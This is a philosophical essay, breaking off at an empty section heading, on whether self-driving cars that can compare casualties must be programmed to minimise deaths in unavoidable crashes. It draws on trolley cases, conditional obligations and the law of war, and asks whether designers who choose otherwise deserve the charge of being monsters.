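# Whether machines that can spare more lives must be programmed to do so, and the "monster" objection to designs that do not

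## The question and the cases it rests on

Self-driving cars and other machines that move among people will sometimes face a crash that nobody can prevent, and their software then determines who gets hurt. How to write that software is a question in applied ethics that grew out of an older argument about killing and saving. Some hold that once a machine can reliably tell which of its options kills fewer people, its designers must make it take that option, and that anyone who knowingly programs it otherwise is a moral monster. Opponents defend designs that respect individual rights, aim at fairness, or protect the people inside the car.

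Much of the dispute can be illustrated by one simple crash. A car carrying one person cannot stop in time and will kill five pedestrians if it stays on course. In version A, the only alternative is to swerve into a wall, which kills the occupant. In version B, the only alternative is to swerve onto the pavement, which kills one bystander who was in no danger before. Both versions are harm trade-offs, choices in which every option harms someone and the options differ in who is harmed or how many. Under the minimising rule, the car takes the option with the fewest expected deaths, whoever the victims are, so it swerves in both versions. Under an occupant-protective rule, the car gives the people inside it priority over those outside, so it stays on course in version A. This rule does not settle version B, because the occupant is safe either way.

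The rule counts expected deaths because a real car would have to work with probabilities. An option's expected deaths are the sum of every affected person's chance of dying. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), the philosopher Patrick Lin imagines a car that must either hit a school bus or drive off a cliff with its one occupant. Thirty people, counting the occupant, are at risk in the collision. If each has a one in three chance of dying, the collision would cause ten expected deaths and the cliff one, so the minimising rule picks the cliff. If the bus were instead a car with five people in it, and each person at risk had a one in ten chance of dying, the collision would cause only 0.6 expected deaths. The rule would then keep the occupant on the road, as it would for any chance below one in six.

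### Three questions that people run together

If such cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do, there may be a duty to deploy them, whatever rule they follow in unavoidable crashes. The argument for this duty is based on total road deaths and has little to do with the crash involving the five pedestrians.

Whether to give the cars the ability to compare casualties is a separate matter. A car can do without it by braking hard in its lane every time. Lin doubts that braking will always be enough, since it may make things worse on a wet road or with a lorry close behind, but he concedes that software for choosing what to hit looks much like a targeting algorithm. The philosopher John Harris, whose objections Nyholm (2023) surveys in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, finds it highly problematic for cars to judge who lives or dies. Engineers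 are nonetheless working on the ability. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a driving component that learns from human preferences between outcomes, with a test set of 200 collision scenarios annotated by people. Its developers trained it under two rules. One minimises casualties, and the other, taken from Kant, forbids treating a person as a mere instrument whatever the result.

Those two training runs leave open whether a car that can compare casualties must follow the minimising rule. The duty to minimise is the alleged obligation to give such a car that rule, and the monster charge is the accusation against people who knowingly refuse to do so.

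Whether self-driving cars should be deployed is a separate question from how they must be programmed to act in a crash. Somebody can believe that a fleet with a rule that protects occupants first ought to be on the road tomorrow, because of all the crashes it would avoid, and still think the rule is wrong. It is also possible to oppose self-driving cars altogether and think that, if they come, they must spare the greater number. So even if these cars would save lives, it takes a separate argument to show that they must spare the most lives in every crash.

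### The moral terms

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures outcomes by welfare and counts everyone's welfare equally. According to the philosopher Frances Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, act consequentialists think that, insofar as more survivors is the greater good, it is always right for anyone to bring that about. On this view the car should swerve in both version A and version B, whether the victim bought the car or was walking to the shops. A careful consequentialist need not endorse the minimising rule, though, because it counts only the number of lives and ignores other things that affect the outcome. Lin had to assume that the thirty lives in the bus example were about equally happy and equally influential. Without that assumption, the victims' ages might change which outcome is best,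 and so might the way people behave once they learn what the cars do.

A constraint is a moral bar on harming someone in certain ways, even when doing so would save more people. Kamm stresses that a constraint takes priority over the greater good rather than being weighed against it, so we may produce the greater good only in ways that respect the constraint. If there is a constraint against steering a car into someone who was safe, the car in version B must stay on course, and adding a sixth pedestrian does not by itself change that. The same idea may apply to version A. Lin observes that a driver who chooses the cliff may be acting nobly, but that it is quite another matter for a machine to impose that sacrifice on someone who never agreed to it.

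A prerogative, unlike a constraint, is a moral permission to give extra weight to oneself or to those one is responsible for. In version A, it would let the occupant prefer her own life to the lives of five strangers. Kamm agrees that a bystander who could save five people by dying in their place has no duty to do so. But that bystander would only be failing to save the five, whereas the occupant's car is about to run them over, so a permission that covers her has to be much broader.

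Any of these verdicts may also depend on whether one judges ex ante, before anyone knows who will be harmed, or ex post, once the victims are known. Suppose the six people in version A know the crash is coming but not who will be in the car. If the car stays on course, each has a five in six chance of dying. If it swerves, each has a one in six chance. Ex ante, all six have reason to want the car to swerve. Ex post, the one killed in her own car has a complaint that the other five do not share. The ex ante argument relies on equal odds, which do not hold for someone who never travels by car, because she knows she will not be the one inside.

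### The tram, the switch and the footbridge

The crash case derives from a tram case that the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in a paper on abortion. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot 1967) challenges a principle used by Catholic moralists, which holds that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though one may not aim at it as an end or a means. Foot tests the principle by comparing two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. In the second, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. We say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, yet most of us are appalled at the idea of the judge framing the innocent man.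 The number of deaths cannot explain this difference, because in both cases one person would die instead of five.

Double effect does offer an explanation. The judge needs the innocent man to die, whereas the driver would be glad if the man on the track found a foothold on the tunnel wall and survived. Foot came to reject this explanation because of a hospital case. Doctors could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they cannot move. His death would be only a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot concluded that the important difference is between negative duties, which are duties not to injure, and positive duties, which are duties to bring aid. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge and the doctors would have to injure one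 person to aid others, and the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure. She added that giving up double effect does not force anyone to let the size of the evil decide every case. The tram case was thus first used in an argument that counting lives is sometimes not enough.

In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) challenged the new explanation with a case in which the driver has fainted and the choice falls to a bystander at a switch (unlike the bystander in version B of the car crash, who is the victim). A driver who does nothing kills five people with his trolley, whereas a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must not throw the switch, but it seemed to Thomson that he may.

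Her footbridge case tests what could make that permissible when other ways of killing one to save five are not. A very heavy man is leaning over the rail of a bridge above the track, and pushing him off would stop the trolley. Everyone Thomson asked said that pushing him would be wrong. Her explanation of the difference has two parts. First, throwing the switch redirects a danger that will kill people anyway so that it threatens fewer people. Second, turning the trolley onto a side track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. The man standing there would not be wronged if the trolley somehow missed him, whereas pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt.

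A simpler explanation is that the pusher uses his victim, while the person at the switch does not. Thomson responded with a case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them. Turning the trolley then uses him as much as pushing would, but she still thought it permissible. In a case from Kamm that bears on machines, the driver, who will otherwise kill the five, can press a button that tips the heavy man off the bridge. Pressing it still seems wrong to her, even though nobody touches him. If she is right, some ways of reducing the number of deaths are impermissible even for a person who is about to kill five.

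Surveys find the same ordering. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) report answers from 70,000 people. Averaged across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one at the switch, 72% in the loop and a still substantial 51% on the footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. The researchers point to two differences between the footbridge and the switch: the man on the bridge dies as a means of saving the five, and killing him takes personal force. The respondents were volunteers on a website, and an estimated third were young college-educated men, so the ordering deserves more trust than the percentages.

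The larger difficulty for the duty to minimise is that an act can be permissible without being required. Everyone Thomson asked said that the trolley driver may turn, but only some said that he must. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* (Sheskin and Baumard 2016) put the two questions to separate groups of Americans recruited online. Switching the trolley from five people to one was acceptable to 70%, but only 36% called it required. When the side track was empty, 92% called switching required, so most participants did think that morality makes some demands. Each group had only about fifty members, and popular opinion does not settle what anyone's duties are. But a defender of the duty to minimise cannot cite people's approval of throwing the switch as evidence that they think it is required.

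The case for "must" is stronger when the person choosing will otherwise do the killing. Foot wrote that the tram's driver must steer towards the one. Thomson returned to the subject in 2008, in a passage that Kamm quotes, with the case of a car whose brakes have failed. Five people are ahead, one is to the right, and steering left would kill the driver, so the case combines versions A and B. Thomson wrote that a driver who just takes his hands off the wheel kills the five and cannot plausibly say that he let them die. By then she had also come to think that a bystander at the switch may not turn the trolley. The case for "must" therefore depends heavily on whether a programmer resembles the tram's driver or a bystander, and philosophers disagree about that.

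### Choosing in advance

Programmers choose a self-driving car's response to an emergency long before the emergency begins. A human driver who is startled by an animal and swerves into a family's car will probably escape prosecution, Lin notes, because a split-second reaction involves no forethought or malice. A programmer works without that pressure, a year or more ahead. She writes a cost function, a formula that scores each possible manoeuvre so that the car can take the one with the lowest score. Any resulting deaths could look like premeditated homicide if she knew the formula would kill people in certain situations, or like gross negligence if she never considered the possibility. Because she had time to deliberate, she lacks the driver's excuse, but that doesn't settle which rule she should have written or whether writing the instruction is morally like performing the act.

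The programmer also has to choose a general rule. Nyholm recalls an ambulance that Kamm imagined in 1996, which must be programmed either always to put speed to the hospital first, even if that means hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. A rule that governs a whole fleet has effects that a single swerve does not have. In Lin's example, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car programmed to minimise deaths would hit him. Once riders know this, some may stop wearing helmets, and the rule could lead to more deaths over the years even though it spares lives in individual crashes. A defender can reply that those deaths should be counted as well. That seems fair, but policymakers would then have to do the calculation, because the car cannot do it by counting the people in front of it.

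Finally, the programmer does not know who any of the victims will be. Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that this sets the cars apart from the trolleys, because a programmer has to work with probabilities and harms of unknown size, while the outcomes in the trolley cases are certain and known. Geoff Keeling has defended the simplified trolley cases as idealisations, comparable to the ideal gas law in physics, which help people clarify their priorities even if no car ever meets one. Nyholm thinks comparing the cars to trolleys should be one method among several.

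The simplified cases also leave out fault. The people on Foot's and Thomson's tracks are all equally innocent, and so are the five pedestrians and the one other person in versions A and B. In real traffic, some people are to blame for the danger, and Nyholm cites Antti Kauppinen's argument that someone whose recklessness created the danger may fairly bear more of the risk. If one of the five ran into the road against a red light, people who agree that the car should swerve for five blameless pedestrians may still disagree about whether her life should count as much as each of the others'.

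## The argument that being able to spare lives creates a duty to do so

People who think a carmaker must install the minimising rule tend to give their reason in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The designer must settle in advance how the machine will respond to a harm trade-off.
2. The machine can reliably tell which of its options would kill fewer people.
3. Giving the machine the minimising rule costs little.
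4. Anyone who can prevent more deaths at little cost, and without wronging anyone, ought to do so.
5. So the designer ought to give the machine the minimising rule.

The argument is incomplete because premise 4 covers only people who can act without wronging anyone, and premises 1 to 3 do not establish whether the minimising rule wrongs anyone. A defender has to add the premise that it wrongs no one, which anyone who believes in constraints will dispute.

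Premise 1 is the hardest to deny, because leaving a situation out of the software also determines what happens in it. A car with no instructions for the crash with the five pedestrians will still do something, most likely brake in its lane and hit them. The technology writer Nicholas Carr makes a similar point in the discussion under his article *Moral code*. He imagines a robot rifleman on a street corner that calculates a 68% chance that a man is about to set off a bomb. A vehicle carrying a dozen soldiers is approaching, and there is no time to ask a human. Carr notes that a rule against robots killing without human approval is itself a moral choice, and in this case it might leave twelve people dead.

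The same example shows how much the argument depends on the words "without wronging anyone". Suppose the bomb would kill all twelve soldiers and shooting the man would prevent the explosion. Holding fire then means 0.68 × 12, or about eight, expected deaths, and shooting means one, so the minimising rule requires the robot to shoot. But it would also require the robot to shoot a man with only a 10% chance of being a bomber, since 0.10 × 12 is still more than one. The robot's estimates may be accurate, and the rule may place no burden on its designer. Many people would still say that shooting a man who is 90% likely to be innocent wrongs him, so they can accept all four premises and reject the conclusion.

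"Little cost" is just as ambiguous, because premise 3 does not specify who bears it. The minimising rule requires the designer only to change a formula and accept any lost sales, but it takes the life of the occupant in version A. Theron Pummer (2016), in *Whether and Where to Give*, explains why this difference matters. A person who could save a drowning child only by sacrificing both legs may decline, but a person who would only muddy her shoes may not. On his account, declining is permissible because of what the helper would have to sacrifice.

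If the designer is the one helping, the helper loses nothing when the occupant dies, and premise 3 is true. Her death then has to be considered under the other condition, by asking whether a designer wrongs her by giving up her life for other people's. If instead the occupant is the one helping, because the car acts on her behalf, premise 3 is plainly false in version A. In version B she loses nothing either way, and everything depends on whether the swerve wrongs the bystander. So two people could agree about premises 1 and 2 and still disagree about what the car should do.

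Philosophers also dispute how great a burden must be before it cancels a duty. In *Oughts and Cans*, Judith Lichtenberg (2010) discusses this question as it applies to aid for the very poor. She challenges the view that morality's demands stay the same whether or not people can meet them, and that people who cannot are at fault. She also doubts that the language of duty and requirement suits such cases. Someone who extended this doubt to machines could hold that a car that spares more lives is better without holding that its designer has a duty to make it.

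### Marcus, Weinberger and Edmonds

In the New Yorker in 2012, the psychologist Gary Marcus predicted that before long it would "no longer be optional for machines to have ethical systems". Carr quotes this prediction and illustrates it with a self-driving car that is crossing a bridge at 50 miles an hour when a scuffle pushes three schoolchildren into its path. The car can swerve off the bridge, possibly killing its owner, or run over the children.

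Marcus's sentence supports only premise 1, though it is sometimes read as an early statement of the duty to minimise. A car programmed never to treat anyone as a mere instrument also has an ethical system, as does one programmed to put its owner first. Carr thinks the difficulty begins here. Two moral people may choose differently on the bridge and each defend the choice as ethical, and more computing power will not settle which of them a manufacturer should copy.

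David Weinberger, a technology writer who once taught philosophy, comes much closer to the full argument in Digital Trends' *Should your self-driving car kill you to save a school bus*. He compares two cars ten years apart. The first detects that the car ahead is braking and moves into the empty next lane. The second is on a road where every car is autonomous and has access to the other cars' plans. It drives into an abutment and kills its owner because the network has calculated that this will save a busload of children. Weinberger thinks the second car should do this. The early cars protect their own occupants because they can do nothing else without knowing what the other cars will do. Once cars are networked, he writes, it would be "immoral and irresponsible" to go on treating self-preservation as the highest value.

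On this argument, cars have a duty to spare more lives once they are able to. But it is doubtful that networking is what makes them able. The car in version A needs no network to detect five people ahead of it and a wall to one side. If its own sensors are good enough, the early cars could already have spared the greater number, and Weinberger's excuse for them fails.

He also explains why a machine should meet a standard that we do not enforce on people. He says we sympathise with a driver who saves herself because we put it down to "genetic wiring", whereas engineers can wire a car to sacrifice its passengers. As examples of better behaviour, he cites medical staff who travel to Ebola outbreaks, teachers who step in front of a gunman and soldiers who throw themselves on grenades. But these people all chose the risk themselves, and we admire them partly because nobody could have demanded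 it. Their actions are therefore poor evidence that a manufacturer may make that choice for a customer.

Weinberger leaves open whether the network should simply count lives. He asks whether it should favor the young, or parents, if it could sacrifice either a mother of twenty-five or a childless man of seventy. Treating all lives as equal may well be the most moral answer, he says, but hospitals don't choose who gets the next organ that way. In a shorter post, *When should your self-driving car kill you?*, he adds that the real question is who decides, since Google's software might rank lives differently from Tesla's.

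A law could at least stop manufacturers from using rival rankings. Writing in the Guardian in 2018, the philosopher David Edmonds looked to the state to impose a rule that minimises loss of life. Such a law would shift the duty from the manufacturer, which would no longer choose the rule, to the legislature, which would have to show that the rule demands little sacrifice and wrongs nobody. A legislature may find this easier in one respect, because it answers to pedestrians as well as to drivers. But passing a law would not resolve the problem of the bystander in version B.

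### Losing an excuse

The step from being able to spare lives to having to spare them owes much of its appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A human driver with half a second to react cannot count the people on either side of the road, so we do not blame her for hitting the larger group. A computer can count them in that time. One commenter on Carr's article points out that even a very cheap processor completes a cycle before the wheels of a car at 50 miles an hour have turned a thousandth of a radian, and he concludes that the car would start braking so early that the dilemma on the bridge would hardly arise. Once the machine can do the counting, its designer can no longer use the excuse that nobody could have done better.

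Because "ought" implies "can", a person has no duty to do what she cannot do, but it does not follow that she has a duty to do whatever she can. Suppose a man is too poor to repay money he borrowed from his sister. If he wins the lottery, he has to repay her, because he owed her the money all along and only his poverty excused him. If his neighbour, who was just as poor, wins the same amount, he can also afford to pay the sister, but he has no duty to because he never borrowed from her.

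The defender of the duty to minimise therefore needs something equivalent to the debt. One candidate is the duty not to kill people with the things one makes, which existed before self-driving cars. It fits version A well, where the car is about to run over five people. If inability was earlier carmakers' only excuse, a manufacturer whose car can avoid the five has no excuse for letting it hit them. But the same duty protects the bystander in version B. It gives the manufacturer a reason to avoid each of the six deaths, and does not by itself require causing one to prevent the other five. Foot's rule for the tram driver would require that, but only if the programmer's position is like the driver's.

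The other candidate is the duty to give aid, which premise 4 describes. This duty does grow with ability. A passer-by who can swim has to do more for a drowning child than one who cannot. But the duty gives way when helping would require a large sacrifice, and most non-consequentialist views do not allow the rescuer to injure a third person to reach the child. A defender who relies on this duty therefore still has to meet the two conditions in premise 4.

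*Puzzling Conditional Obligations* (2021) suggests that a duty that starts only when someone acquires an ability should normally be bad to violate, but no better to fulfil than never to have. For example, breaking a promise is bad, but nobody thinks we should make promises just so that we can keep them. The duty of rich people to give to charity is puzzling because it does not fit this pattern. Giving does positive good, so there is as much reason to become rich in order to give as there is to give once one is rich.

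Sparing lives is more like charity than like making a promise. If it is good for a car that can compare casualties to spare the greater number, there is also a reason to build cars that can make the comparison. It is therefore hard to base the duty to minimise casualties on the value of the lives saved and still limit it to firms that already have the technology. The reason to build such cars may be weaker than a duty, since the technology may be expensive to develop, but it still counts against a manufacturer that leaves the ability out to avoid the duty.

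### The firm that need not build anything

A carmaker might reply that nobody could have complained if it had never made a self-driving car. If saving no lives would have been permissible, it is hard to see how saving some, but fewer than it could, would be wrong.

*Twin pregnancy reduction is not an 'all or nothing' problem* recounts a case that the philosopher Joe Horton described in 2017. A building is about to collapse on two children. An observer can do nothing, save one child and have her arms crushed, or save both and suffer the same injury. It seems permissible for her to do nothing, because losing both arms is too much to ask. Yet it seems wrong to save only one, because she could save the other child as well without any further sacrifice.

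Pummer reached a similar view independently, using an example with runaway trains. One train is heading for one person and another for a hundred people. You can stop either train, but not both, by putting your arm on the track. You may keep your arm, but if you are going to give it up, it would be wrong to save the one person instead of the hundred. The general principle is that it is wrong to do something much worse than an available alternative when the better act requires no greater sacrifice from you and other things are equal. Pummer calls the duty to save the hundred if you are going to save anyone a conditional obligation.

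Jeff McMahan found this hard to believe, since it means that the only person who does wrong may be the only one who does any good. Pummer replies that the options available can change the status of an act. Losing an arm to save one person is heroic when that is all you can do. If losing the same arm could have saved a hundred people, saving only one involves deliberately refusing to do far more good at no extra sacrifice. He also considers the claim that people may do what they like with what is theirs, which a manufacturer might make about its software. Suppose you have $1,000 that you need not give away, and giving it would save either one stranger or a hundred, depending on your choice. Owning the money does not seem to make it permissible to save only the one.

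Neither Horton nor Pummer applies these arguments to carmakers, but they extend easily. Suppose a firm's cars would replace human drivers who kill 1,000 people a year (the figures are invented). If the firm builds nothing, all 1,000 die. If it sells cars with an occupant-protective rule, 300 die, and if it sells cars with the minimising rule, 290 die. Suppose also that entering the market is so expensive and risky that the firm is free to stay out, and that both kinds of car cost the same to make. By Pummer's reasoning, the firm may build nothing or sell the minimising cars, but it would be wrong to sell the occupant-protective ones, because ten more people a year would die than with the minimising cars, for no benefit that could justify it.

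This is a success for the ability argument, but the argument has an awkward consequence. Horton noticed that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, it seems to follow that we ought to choose the permissible one. In his case, this means that someone who is unwilling to save both children ought to save neither. For the firm, it means that if the managers refuse to install the minimising rule, which would save ten more lives, they ought to build nothing, and 1,000 people will die each year instead of 300.

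Horton's solution is that willingness changes the duty. Someone who is willing to lose her arms for one child can no longer cite that loss as a reason for not saving both, so she ought to save both. If she will not, she ought to do the next best thing and save one. A firm that has already decided to enter the market would be in the same position. It ought to sell the minimising cars or, failing that, the others rather than none.

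Pummer raises two problems for Horton's view in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019). First, anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so the view implies that nobody who makes one goes beyond the call of duty. Second, the view oddly requires less of ungenerous people. If two people both stand by and keep their arms, it implies that the one who was willing to give them up has done wrong, while the one who never considered it has not.

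Pummer himself proposes rejecting the inference that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to choose the permissible one. He imagines that you can save a hundred children by dying horribly, or save the same hundred and also prevent another child from losing a foot by dying in the same way. Saving only the hundred is wrong, because saving the foot as well would require no further sacrifice. But it would be absurd to conclude that if you are not going to save the foot, you must let the hundred die. Pummer says instead that you have a conditional permission. If you are not going to do the best thing, you may do the next best thing, and you may also do nothing. The firm's case is closer to this one than to the collapsing building, because the difference between the two rules is small compared with the difference between making the cars and not making them. If Pummer is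 right, the managers who refuse to install the minimising rule do wrong by selling their cars, but they are not morally required to close the factory.

People who are told that the middle option is wrong might do nothing instead. Pummer discusses this worry in connection with charity, where someone told that it is wrong to give to a mediocre cause might stop giving. He doubts that readers would react this way, and adds that the best charities do so much more good than the others that a few donors who switched to them would make up for many who gave up. This second reply does not apply to the invented carmaker, because a firm that changes its rule saves ten more people, while a firm that abandons the market saves seven hundred fewer. Seventy firms would have to change their rule to make up for one that withdrew. So even if selling occupant-protective cars is wrong, it does not follow that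 a government should forbid it or that critics should shame the firms that do it.

Most of the analogy's weak points lie in Pummer's phrase "other things equal". In the collapsing building, the better option also saves the child whom the observer would have saved anyway, so nobody loses by it. But in version A, each rule saves someone whom the other would kill. Pummer considers a similar variant, where you can give up your arms to save either one child or five others. He still thinks it wrong to save the one, but admits that this claim is less intuitive. The claim also depends on the view that we should save the greater number when nothing else distinguishes the groups, which most people accept and a few well-known philosophers reject.

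More seriously, Pummer assumes throughout that the acts he compares harm nobody and infringe nobody's rights. In his railway case, choosing the track with the hundred people on it rather than doing nothing causes no one's death, whereas the bystander in version B would die because the car swerved into her. Applying his principle to that crash requires assuming that the swerve does not wrong her, which the numbered argument left out.

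The two kinds of car may also differ in cost to the firm. A small difference would probably not matter. Pummer thinks it would still be wrong to save the one person if saving the hundred meant getting a sore throat as well as losing your arm. But the firm might lose customers who refuse to buy a car that could sacrifice them. With the invented figures, the minimising cars save 710 people a year and the others 700. If more than about 1.4% of buyers kept driving themselves instead, the minimising cars would save fewer people overall, and selling them would no longer be the better option.

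Thomas Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, thinks that Horton and Pummer only half-heartedly reject consequentialism, because they presume that we should do the most good and then excuse people when the sacrifice is too great. A more thorough opponent would deny the presumption. On that view, a firm that has no duty to do the most good needs no excuse for doing less. Cases like the collapsing building are hard for Sinclair's side, because leaving the second child to die for no reason seems wrong. But one could explain that by saying that the observer owes something to that particular child, without supposing that she has a duty to bring about the best result.

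Philosophers have disagreed about whether Horton's case applies to a practical question. Räsänen applied it to the decision to reduce a twin pregnancy to a single one, and *Twin pregnancy reduction is not an 'all or nothing' problem* replies by rejecting the comparison. For carmakers, the comparison is strongest when one design would save additional people at no extra cost and without endangering anyone else. It provides a good argument against leaving out a better pedestrian sensor that costs nothing, but it is much less clear that it counts against designing a car not to swerve into a bystander.

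### A test case from the law of war

Armies faced a version of this question before carmakers did. A guided bomb can spare civilians whom an unguided one would kill, so lawyers and philosophers have had to ask whether a state that owns guided bombs must use them. If being able to spare lives ever creates a duty to do so, we would expect it to in this case.

The main legal text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan an attack to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing their weapons and methods, so as to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. In *The New Way of War*, Oren Gross (2016) stresses that this duty is additional to the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An attack that passes the proportionality test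 can still be unlawful if the commander could feasibly have carried it out with less harm to civilians. What is feasible depends on the means available to the commander, so the duty seems bound to become more demanding as weapons improve.

Most lawyers nevertheless did not go so far as to recognize a duty to use precision weapons. Gross reviews what they wrote after the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo campaign of 1999, in which guided munitions had performed well. Frederic Borch held that planners had to think harder than before about harm to civilians, but that no law required them to use guided bombs. Puckett found no basis for such a requirement in the treaties, though Belt saw a customary rule emerging for attacks in cities. One difficulty was that poorer states could not afford the weapons, and the law of war traditionally binds all sides equally. Michael Schmitt answered that the standard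 is the same for everyone in the abstract but in practice requires more of states that can do more.

Gross built on this to defend a duty to use armed drones where they would spare civilians. He knew of no treaty or settled custom that required it, but argued that it follows from the basic principles of the law, above all the duty to take precautions. He conceded that the more advanced weapon is not always the safer one. In a built-up area full of dust and glass, for example, a helicopter's unguided cannon may be more accurate than a laser-guided missile. The duty is therefore to use whichever weapon would do less harm in each case.

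He then faces the carmaker's problem, because if only states with drones have to use them, a state might decide not to acquire any. Gross asks, but does not answer, whether such a duty would lead governments to spend on other weapons instead, and whether it must therefore extend to developing or buying drones, or even to sharing them with states that have none. The reasoning in *Puzzling Conditional Obligations* suggests that states have at least some reason to acquire drones if the duty is meant to benefit the civilians it spares. But Gross warns that drones may also make governments more willing to go to war, since few of their own soldiers will die.

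The best-known philosophical argument for a duty to use drones is about protecting a state's own soldiers. In "Moral Predators" (2010), Bradley Strawser proposed a principle of unnecessary risk (quoted in full in Peter Olsthoorn's *Killing from a Safe Distance*, 2022). Under this principle, anyone who orders somebody to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, avoid exposing her to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could. The chosen means must also not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. Strawser concludes that states have a duty to use drones, since a drone can do the job of a manned aircraft without endangering a pilot.

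Strawser's principle protects the people a commander sends into danger, while Article 57 protects civilians near the target. These aims can conflict, as they did over Kosovo, where NATO lost nobody and about 500 civilians died. Olsthoorn cites the military ethicist Martin Cook, who says the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks soldiers must accept some such risk for the sake of civilians. Olsthoorn notes that a drone may remove the conflict because it can fly low and slowly with nobody on board.

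In a car, the occupants are in the pilot's position and the pedestrians are in the civilians' position. Neither duty is a rule to minimise total deaths. Applied to the road, Strawser's principle would be closer to a rule that protects the occupants, though it would not allow protecting them through an injustice to others. Article 57 would favour the pedestrians. It requires commanders to minimise harm to civilians but not to include enemy soldiers in the count, so even on the strictest reading it does not require an army to choose the option that kills the fewest people in total.

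A more important difference between the weapons and the crash is that the swerve in version B saves five people by killing a sixth who would otherwise have been safe. When a commander replaces an unguided bomb with a guided one aimed at the same target, civilians are spared without any such death, so nobody has a complaint about the change, except perhaps about its cost. The corresponding improvement in a car would be better brakes, or a sensor that detects pedestrians sooner.

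The precedent therefore gives more support to the duty to deploy. *When human beings are like drunk robots* similarly argues that selling driverless vehicles is unethical as long as they are no safer than human drivers, but that once they pose less risk to third parties, it should be illegal for people to drive themselves. Even such a ban would shift some danger from one person to another, since the new cars would kill some people whom human drivers would not have killed. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) treat such shifts as the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons. They think some of these weapons would be permissible because they can redistribute risk fairly, and they deliberately avoid resting the case on the total number of deaths. A fleet of safer cars might pass the same test if nearly everyone's risk went down. It could do so with either rule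 installed, so passing would not settle whether the car in version B should swerve.

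## The charge that only a monster would program a machine to let more people die

Suppose a carmaker's fleet has the version A crash twenty times a year. The cars stay on course, and a hundred pedestrians die. Under the minimising rule, twenty occupants would die instead. The designer knew this when she wrote the software. By the end of the first year she has crash reports naming the victims, and she could change the rule overnight with a software update, but she doesn't. According to the monster charge, nobody with an ordinary concern for human life could leave the rule in place.

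The charge is strongest when one compares the programmer with a human driver. The programmer had time to think, so she lacks what Lin calls "the sanctuary of reasonable instincts". In a press interview reposted by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, Lin expected a legal challenge even where the machine does exactly what a person would have done, because only the programmer decided in advance. A driver who kills five people cannot undo that choice, however much he wants to, whereas the programmer could change the design on any day and repeats her choice each day she does not.

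So the designer has no excuse, but she may not need one. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but denies deserving blame for it, whereas someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong. Panic excuses the driver but not the calm designer. She needs an excuse only if her rule was wrong, however, and her opponents still have to show that it was. Her forethought doesn't show this, because a designer who installs the minimising rule acts with just as much forethought. Lin remarks in Fortune's *autonomous car ethics* (2016) that a programmed collision is premeditated. This applies at least as well to a car that swerves into a bystander in version B as to one that brakes in its lane.

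### A wrong design and a vicious designer

Even if the minimising rule is right and every other rule is wrong, a designer who chose another rule is not necessarily a bad person. For centuries doctors did great harm by bleeding their patients, and many of those doctors were devoted to them. Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* cites an argument by the philosopher Byron Williston that people caught in moral dilemmas may act wrongly without deserving blame. Calling someone a monster goes further than blaming her, because a person can deserve blame for a single lapse, whereas "monster" implies that something is wrong with her character.

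A wrong design makes its designer a monster only if she knew what the rule would do, did not care that the victims would die, and had no reason that a decent person could act on.

When software kills people, its developers often did not know that it would. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that the developers of autonomous systems may not be to blame for the harm these systems do. Large teams build them, much of their programming comes from machine learning, and nobody can fully predict what they will do on the street. A company could make this argument about a car that learned its crash behaviour from driving data, but not about a written instruction to rank occupants above pedestrians, because pedestrian deaths are the predictable result of that instruction.

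It is harder to say whether the designer must also know that her rule is wrong. Goetze describes two opposing views. Michael Zimmerman thinks a person is to blame for acting in moral ignorance only if the ignorance results from something she did while knowing it was wrong. George Sher thinks she can be responsible without ever having been aware of doing wrong, as long as the ignorance comes from the beliefs and dispositions that make her who she is. A designer who reached a mistaken rule through honest thought is probably not to blame on Zimmerman's view but may be on Sher's, so a defender of the monster charge would do better to start from Sher's.

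A designer is indifferent if the deaths count for little in her thinking, and one crash is poor evidence of that. In Foot's hospital case, the doctors who refuse to make the lethal gas let five patients die, and nobody infers that they don't care about the five. The designer's choices when she can prevent deaths without endangering anyone else are better evidence. If she pays for a better pedestrian sensor and reads the crash reports, the deaths matter to her.

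A programmer's sincerity is not enough to make her reasons decent. Some inquisitors who burned heretics sincerely believed they were saving souls. A better test is whether someone who cared about the victims could give the reason to their families. "We would have had to kill a person who was safe" passes this test, even if the families reject it, but "The fix would have delayed the launch by a week" fails.

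### Three designers

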